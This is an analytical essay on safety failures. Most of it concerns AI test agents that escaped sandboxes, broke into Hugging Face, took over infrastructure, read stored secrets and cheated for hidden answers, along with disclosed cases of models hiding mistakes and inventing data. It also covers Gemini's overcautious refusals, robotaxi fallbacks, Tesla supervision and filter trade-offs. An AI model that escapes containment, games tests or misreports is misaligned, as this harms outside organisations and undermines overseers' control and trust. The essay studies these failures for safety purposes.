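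That would probably have changed the decision to start again. Fixing the flaw and checking for anything left behind is a sensible response when an outsider breaks into a server. But here the intruders were the models OpenAI was testing, and on 7 July it gave them the same tasks again, with the same incentives to cheat.

Early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. An agent reached it at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

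A longer stop after 5 July would have been more disruptive than one in June. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide on safeguards, so a long delay to the results could hold up a release. But the responders now had evidence that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the package service, which connected every sandbox to the outside, had just proved breakable. Resuming only the tests that could run without that service might have been a reasonable compromise.

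The two-day stop of 5 to 7 July also weakens the case that any earlier stop would have prevented the break-in. If the staff on call had halted the run on 27 June, fixed the same flaw and restarted two days later, the agents would probably have found another way out, as they did in July. A stop in June would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out why so many agents were trying to leave.

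OpenAI did something closer to this with another model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few employees access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its tests before deployment had not covered, and paused access. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before letting a limited number of people use the model again. It published this account on 20 July, the day it learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

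### The break-in and the delay in noticing it

On 9 July an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then went through the package service. Over the next two days, agents on several test runs worked out that Hugging Face might have material related to their tasks. They got into its production systems on 11 July, and within 13 hours they had gone from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure.

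None of OpenAI's safeguards detected this while it was happening. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

The first alarm to get a full response came on 19 July. Agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a security tool detected them doing something unusual with credentials for the company's package service. The alarm was unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its part in that break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package service.

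Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The delay was long for agents that can try many things at once and work around the clock, though it would be short for many human intruders.

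On 20 July, 55 days after the first observation in May, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in, so the two companies had been separately investigating the same attack.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely that day, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and removed the package service from research sandboxes. It announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

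OpenAI eventually lost much more than two days of testing. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. OpenAI might have slowed down even without the incident, because it was also worried about the abilities of its next model, Astra. Hugging Face also had costs, which OpenAI had never considered when deciding whether to stop a test.

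### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym's creators have suggested, and others may just be very hard, but an agent can't easily tell which. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep trying, and during the test it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, to find the upper limit of their abilities. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start examining its sandbox and eventually find the board. OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Nothing in the test rewarded an agent for reporting that a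 task seemed to have no solution, so the models had little reason to give up.

It makes sense that OpenAI would keep unsolved tasks in a test. They don't help to compare today's models, which all score zero on them, but they would show at once if a new model was much better. OpenAI could have kept them and still limited the effort spent on each, or let agents stop without a penalty. A limit would have made the measurement of maximum ability somewhat less complete, which is a real drawback, but a small one if the limit mainly affected tasks that nobody has ever solved.

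The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answers from a simpler form of cheating. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and had concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended software flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. Booth, writing a month before OpenAI published its full account, reported that the stolen information had helped the models score higher, which now appears to be wrong.

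The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the test had a rule that did not exist. This makes the incident harder to foresee from the test's design. OpenAI could have examined its grader, seen that material stolen from Hugging Face would not satisfy it, and concluded that the agents had no reason to steal. But the agents acted on their beliefs about the grader, which they wrote down in reasoning that nobody was monitoring.

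The impossible tasks explain why agents looked for a way out better than they explain why the agents found one. Such tasks also turn up in ordinary work, where a file may be missing or a website down. The accidents of 8 and 12 May were of this kind. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make sure every task in training runs of this size can be solved as intended, so safeguards have to work even when some can't be.

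### The disclosures of September 2026

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on other people's websites. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, the company described the episode as misalignment similar to the Hugging Face case and said that it and other developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident.

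The wiki case seems to be another example of incomplete containment, since agents could write to a site they should not have been writing to. The harm was presumably minor, but outsiders had to work out from a public edit history what OpenAI already knew. Other developers could have used that information to check whether their own agents were doing the same.

On 16 September OpenAI published its promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes the six as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. This process addresses the weakness that had kept the late May observation from going further.

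These cases differ in type from the break-in. A sandbox cannot stop a model from inventing a number in a report it was supposed to write. Training should have prevented that, but most likely it hid the fault instead, as can happen when a grader rewards invented results along with real ones. A model might also make things up because its training never covered that kind of situation, in which case the safeguard was only incomplete.

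Two days later, on 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, which turned out to have the same name as a real one. The sandbox should also have been offline, but internet access had been left on by mistake. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

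The Gemini case also belongs with the absent or incomplete measures, but here the absence was accidental. OpenAI had deliberately connected its sandboxes to the package service, and its agents had to defeat a barrier to get out, whereas Gemini only had to use an open connection. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, calls it human error, which seems right, though it may have been more a misunderstanding than a wrong setting. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on how the tests should run and what safeguards they needed. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. If one side thought the connection should be off and the other assumed it could be on, checking the settings would not have revealed a mistake, because neither side had written down what they should be.

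OpenAI had described a similar gap in August, in a statement on tests by outside organisations. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute said a possible cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access.

In Google's case the last safeguard worked. Gemini stopped once it identified the systems it was in as those of real companies, and it reportedly took no information. A reviewer reading the logs would have had trouble catching the incident earlier. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At one in 10,000, a batch of 3,000 simulations has only about a 26% chance of containing a case, and the reviewer would then have to recognise it among thousands of attacks that were part of the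 exercise.

Irregular also says that the disclosures by several of its customers all stem from one faulty scenario, so counting incidents by company would count the same mistake several times. The disclosures are weaker evidence of how often tests go wrong than of how widely one error can spread when competing companies use the same tester.

Neither company appears to have been legally obliged to tell the public. According to Booth, California's and New York's laws on AI safety incidents apply only where there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework is voluntary. Irregular notified the companies in late July. Google decided that the case did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed the case seven weeks later, after the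 Wall Street Journal had reported it. The silence probably did little damage this time, because another of Irregular's customers had disclosed the same fault on 30 July and Irregular had already fixed it.

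## Safety measures that caused harm, and human supervision that did not prevent it

The safeguards around OpenAI's and Google's hacking tests were missing, incomplete or ignored. A safety measure can also cause harm while it is running, sometimes even when it works as designed. Fallbacks are especially prone to this because a fallback is itself an action. A self-driving car that pulls over has to drive to the roadside first, and one that stops where it is can block other road users.

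Designers choose fallbacks in advance for the emergencies they can foresee. But the system handles most ordinary trouble without a fallback, so the situations that trigger one tend to be those nobody foresaw. The system may also have to choose between several fallbacks using the same sensors and software that have just made an error.

Makers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a fallback should reach. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates how safe the state is. The industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky thing the car could do.

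### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in central San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She was seriously injured.

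Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The reports and Koopman's reconstruction together give the sequence of events almost to the hundredth of a second.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
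| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the taxi is already moving |
| 5.8 | The taxi notices a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

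After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car, and how badly. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. Just before this impact, the pedestrian was so low and so close that the laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and selected the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

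The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the taxi still had some way to go. With a correct map, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

The software's error was about where the woman was, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped with this decision. It had lost track of her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, but it treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person who might be hurt. One camera showed her legs throughout the manoeuvre, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The taxi stopped only because her body was holding it back. One wheel spun, the readings from the wheels no longer matched, and the software treated this as a malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel, the taxi might otherwise have continued for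 up to 100 feet.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the taxi could have avoided the woman completely and criticises it for speeding up while she was crossing its lane. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The figures support Exponent on this narrow point, since the taxi would have had to start braking the instant she landed to avoid her. But they agree about what came next. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

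The obvious alternative was for the car to stay put until a person had checked the scene. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so waiting three or four seconds after the first stop would have had a human connected before the car moved again. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, and says that no car should move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car.

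Cars that stop and wait can block the road. Cruise knew this well. Two months before the accident, a line of its taxis had stopped in the North Beach district, and the city had complained repeatedly about cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism pushed the designers towards getting cars off the road quickly. If he is right, Cruise accepted a greater risk of a harm that had not happened yet in order to reduce one that everybody could see.

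California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it did so because the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and because Cruise had not disclosed it at their meeting the day after the accident (California DMV, 2023). It says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video to officials, though the internet connection was poor in several meetings, and found no proof of intent to deceive. It also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, and that Cruise's representatives said nothing about it because they expected the video to "speak for itself".

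In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over when the car should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that the update would have kept the taxi still on 2 October. The repair had to pass that test, but the test was easy because the engineers already knew what the car should have done. A more general repair would have changed what the car does when it cannot identify what it has hit.

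There will never be much evidence of how well the remedy worked on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that the recall was intended to address the defect and that Cruise had stopped operating.

### Too many questions at once

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in San Francisco, had a fallback much closer to what Koopman wanted. Its cars could request help from a person when there was uncertainty in the driving software.

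On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

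*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, which made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. One stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters going to the substation where the power cut had started.

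An invented example shows why a fallback that works for one car can fail for hundreds. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so the team can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests come in each minute and hardly anyone waits. During a power cut, the number rises to 25. The team can still answer four-fifths of them, but the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

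The method fails in this example even though the staff make no mistakes and work at their usual speed, because it depends on cars needing help at different times. That is a reasonable assumption if the cause is a badly parked lorry, but in a power cut every car meets the same problem within minutes. Koopman's advice to wait for a human remains sound for a car that has just hit somebody, because hundreds of cars rarely have collisions at once.

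A stopped robotaxi can lengthen the queue for help, because it blocks the cars behind it and they may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in pictures from that night were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam means releasing the cars in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each one as a separate case. Smith wrote part of the piece before Waymo gave its explanation, and he considered three possible causes: the phone network had gone down, the cars had rejected the advice they got, or requests had exceeded the capacity to deal with them. Waymo's account supports the third.

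The same event overloaded both the staff who were supposed to get the cars out of trouble and the staff who were supposed to help when that failed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the cars' driving, but the requests for confirmation were part of the software. Waymo says that it introduced them early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The precaution caused almost no trouble with a small fleet but became a hazard as the fleet grew, even though no one had changed it.

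One alternative, which Waymo has since chosen, was to let the cars handle dark signals without asking a human. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The risk is that a car confidently gets a junction wrong and nobody checks. During the December outage, for example, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be a mistake. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, partly because its cars had trouble at junctions under manual traffic control. Nothing suggests that the change after the outage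 caused this trouble, but asking a human is worth the delay at such junctions.

Waymo could also have suspended the service sooner. Firefighters were on their way to the substation at 2:18 p.m., but Waymo did not stop taking passengers until 5:55 p.m. An earlier stop would have stranded people trying to get home in the blackout, and the cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space. Reported incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Stopping a fleet therefore takes hours and works best when someone begins it before it looks necessary.

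A third option was to have more staff on hand. Outsiders can't easily judge how many would have been enough, because at a hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. It said it had introduced a triage system and trained its hotline staff better.

The repair was for power cuts, but the next problem was flooding. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

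### Gemini's images of people

A measure that changes a model's answers can also do harm by changing answers it shouldn't. In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. About three weeks later it switched off the ability to make pictures of people, after users got historically inaccurate images, such as ones showing German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian. Gemini also refused some users' ordinary requests.

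*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes two separate faults in Gemini's image generator. Google had tuned it to avoid known problems with such tools, including violent or sexual pictures and a tendency to show only one type of person. Someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range of people. The first fault was that the tuning also produced a range when the request clearly ruled it out. The second was that the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

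These faults need different repairs, though they look related. An overcautious model refuses harmless requests too often, and developers can reduce this by making it less ready to refuse. That would not have helped with the soldiers, because Gemini answered that request and the safety measure made the answer wrong. Developers who only counted refusals would have missed this fault.

Google could have launched without the tuning for variety, but that would probably have repeated the older failure, in which a request for "someone walking a dog" keeps producing people of the same ethnicity. A narrower rule that added variety only when the user had left ethnicity open would have been better, though the program would have had to recognize those cases. This is easy when the request states an ethnicity, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog." A request for a medieval king of England implies an ethnicity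 without mentioning one, so the narrower rule would still have made some mistakes of the same kind, but fewer.

Switching off all images of people was a crude fallback that also blocked the harmless ones. It was still a good choice, since hardly anyone depends on a chatbot for pictures of people. Raghavan did not say why the model had grown more cautious over time. If Google had not understood the cause, this second fault could have come back after the relaunch.

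### The driver as the safety measure

Both taxi companies had remote human supervisors. In the Cruise accident, they were a few seconds too late to prevent the dragging, and they did little in response to what they saw. One remote operator had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the accident from a bystander. Cruise first classed the accident as a minor collision, based on the remote team's report. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into the June alarm and still let the hacking test run.

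Koopman thinks Cruise took the human safety drivers out of its cars too early, and that a safety driver would probably have stopped the car before it dragged anybody. A person in the driving seat can act at once and has only one car to watch. But they have to keep paying attention, and the main evidence on whether people can do that comes from Tesla.

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary, so the driver is the main safety measure. As a second measure, the car checks for signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel, and warns the driver if it finds none.

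NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but sent out a software update that makes warnings more prominent, adds checks when a driver turns on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspends the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

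When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had linked 467 crashes to the problem. In 211 of them, the car hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers appeared to have misused the system. The regulator concluded that Autopilot let drivers do a lot but monitored them too weakly, which left a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

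When NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. In a letter to Tesla that May, the regulator counted 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. It also objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crash count can't show that the update was useless unless we also know how far those cars had driven and how many crashes to expect without the update. The objection about opting in is stronger because it doesn't depend on statistics. The drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose it. The inquiry was still open in 2025, with no published finding on whether the remedy was adequate.

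Tesla could have allowed automatic steering only on the kinds of road it was designed for. That would have relied on maps, which can be wrong, as Cruise's map was, and drivers on other roads would have lost whatever help the system gives them. Tesla could also have checked more strictly where drivers are looking. But strict monitoring raises false alarms, for instance when sunglasses hide the eyes, and drivers who get too many look for a way to stop them. Even a driver who is looking straight at the road can react too late because an uneventful hour has dulled their mind.

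Drivers become worse at supervising automation as it improves. A driver who has to correct the system every few minutes stays in practice and knows not to trust it, but one who has to correct it once a year has thousands of uneventful trips in which to learn that watching is pointless. The more reliable system may still be safer overall, but its makers can't count on the driver to catch its remaining errors.

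### Policies that require a human

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. The technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that the approach is mistaken. The policies cover decisions such as who gets a benefit or who stays in jail before trial, and they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it for good reasons. Green argues that research shows people are mostly unable to do this, and that training them or explaining the algorithm's output has not reliably helped.

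Green's more important claim is that human oversight makes things worse by letting agencies justify systems they could not otherwise defend. An agency can admit that its algorithm makes serious errors and adopt it anyway, on the grounds that a person will check each case. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who usually had little time and no say in whether to use the system.

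Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show by experiment that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This approach could also fail, because the experiments may not resemble real use, and a system that passed them might get too little human attention in a situation nobody had tested. The process would also delay systems that are better than the tired officials they would assist.

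The best evidence for Green's view comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately made some of the machine's suggestions wrong. In a 2023 study of automation bias led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, which is when supervision is most needed, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

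In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment closer to the decisions Green had in mind. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions, and they were just as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. A policy that requires human oversight does not filter out bad advice if the overseers give it the same weight as good advice.

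*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So human supervisors are most useful while they are still better at the task than the system, an advantage they are losing in a growing number of fields.

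I don't think this settles whether human oversight is worthwhile, because these experiments mostly measure average accuracy. A supervisor who made routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevented one disaster in several thousand cases. Few experiments run long enough to detect this. The Tesla crashes suggest that people are also bad at preventing disasters that come without warning and leave only a few seconds to react, but someone with a day to review a decision is in a much better position.

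The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also reply, in *Humans in the Loop*, that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also slow a process down, treat the people affected with dignity, or be answerable for the outcome. The scholars agree that lawmakers often add a human without deciding which of these roles they want, and then give that human no means of performing it. Someone whose job is to slow things down needs the authority to delay, while someone who has to catch errors needs time and a source of information other than the system.

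Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, saw the power cut as a reason to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A rule that only required a human to be available would not have changed anything that evening, because Waymo already had remote staff and they were busy. A useful rule would have to limit how many cars may need help at once and how long they may wait for it.

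## Weighing missed dangers against false alarms

Waymo could have made its cars request help less often, but some would then have driven through junctions where they needed it. Most safety measures involve a choice like this. A filter, for instance, scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold its developers choose. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To choose sensibly, developers have to put both errors on a common scale, for example by asking how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

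### An invented choice between two filters

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its developers can use a strict filter or a lenient one.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Misses per day | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms per day | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |

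Each day, the strict filter prevents 15 more misses but causes 45,000 more false alarms, or 3,000 for each miss prevented. It is worth having only if one miss is worse than about 3,000 false alarms. That is clearly the case when a miss means a usable recipe for nerve gas, but not when it means a rude poem.

The figure of 3,000 comes from dividing 0.45% of ten million by 15% of 100. It depends heavily on the number of dangerous requests, which developers know least about because they can't count the ones they miss. The break-even point would fall to 300 false alarms per miss if there were 1,000 dangerous requests a day, and rise to 30,000 if there were ten.

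Dangerous requests are so rare that almost all the requests that either filter blocks are harmless. About one in 530 of the requests that the strict filter blocks is dangerous, compared with about one in 64 for the lenient filter. Staff who checked the strict filter's blocks by hand would spend nearly all their time on harmless requests and would probably stop paying attention.

Developers can also make each false alarm less harmful by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the strict filter is worth using when a missed danger is worse than 300 refusals.

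### Attackers who retry, and harms of unequal size

The calculation counts every dangerous request as a single attempt, but an attacker can rephrase a request that fails. If attempts succeed independently of one another, an attacker needs about 14 for an even chance of getting past the strict filter and about three for the lenient one. After 100 attempts, both filters have almost certainly let something through, so the strict filter mainly delays a patient attacker.

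That time is useful if the company acts during it. Suppose it closes an account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has a 14% chance of getting past the strict filter before losing the account, compared with 49% for the lenient one. But an innocent person who makes 1,000 harmless requests has about an 88% chance of losing their account under the strict filter, compared with about 1.4% under the lenient one. The company could hardly enforce the rule with the strict filter unless a person reviewed each case first.

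The sum also gives every miss the same weight. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) estimate risk by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, and note that most AI agent failures are harmless while some are catastrophic. The average severity then depends almost entirely on a few catastrophic failures.

Suppose 99 of the 100 dangerous requests would each do as much harm as 100 false alarms, and the last one as much as a million. The average is about 10,100, so the strict filter's 15 extra catches seem to prevent harm equal to about 151,500 false alarms, far more than the 45,000 it adds. But if both filters would catch the worst request anyway, those 15 catches prevent harm equal to only 1,500 false alarms. Knowing which dangerous requests a filter misses is therefore more useful than knowing how many.

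Even a serious miss is usually only one step towards a disaster. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) model a complex scientific process as a series of steps, each requiring an answer from the chatbot. They give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and partial answers might be enough for some steps. But the model helps explain why they worry most about universal jailbreaks, which can make all the steps succeed together.

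### Anthropic's filters in 2025 and 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic has published figures for several versions.

| | Early prototype (2025) | Improved version (2025) | Production version (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of red-teaming | Under 5% of automated attacks, compared with 86% without the filter | One high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
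| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | More than the improved version | 23.7% | 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters needed |

Anthropic's two good results from 2025, resistance to human attackers and few false alarms, came from different filters. About 183 people attacked the early prototype, and Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total for partial successes. The prototype was hard to defeat, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The improved version refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 than the model did without a filter. However, Anthropic tested that version with automated attacks, which can't adapt to a filter as a determined person can.

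Sharma and colleagues set limits on refusals, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of longer conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. They did not try to say how many false alarms a miss is worth. People can probably agree on a limit like this more easily than on how to weigh a catastrophe against refusals, but the limit still implies a weighting. Developers who stop at 0.5 points have decided that catching more attacks is not worth the extra refusals.

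The 2026 version did much better at combining strength with usability. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk weakness they found took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call a weakness high-risk if an attack using it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the previous generation's rate, the red-teamers would have found about four in the same number of attempts, so finding only one is encouraging, but it could easily be luck.

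The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's benefit. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new thresholds, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement must have come from changes other than the new design. The saving in computing is much larger and doesn't depend on a few rare events. If the older filters still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. Anthropic's later testing revealed ways past the 2025 filters, though using them tended to make the model's answers worse.

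### Failure mode and effects analysis

A filter can miss dangers or raise false alarms, but it can also crash, slow the chatbot down, or raise correct alarms that nobody reads. Engineers have long ranked such failures with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to 1949 and a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

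A team lists the failure modes, with the causes and effects of each, and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. A detection score of 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

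Here are two invented entries for a chatbot's filter.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a request for help with a biological weapon | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| The filter blocks students' chemistry questions | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |

The method ranks a possible mass killing and a common annoyance as equally urgent. It multiplies the scores for severity and occurrence, so a high occurrence score can make up for a low severity score, although the scores are only ranks. Raising the severity score from 5 to 10 doubles the product, whether the harm is twice as great or a million times as great.

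Engineers have long known about this flaw. According to Quality Digest, the older method already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The 2008 edition of the manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, added a suggestion that teams should not use the product as their main measure of risk (AIAG 2008). Even so, some customers made suppliers take action whenever the product exceeded a fixed number.

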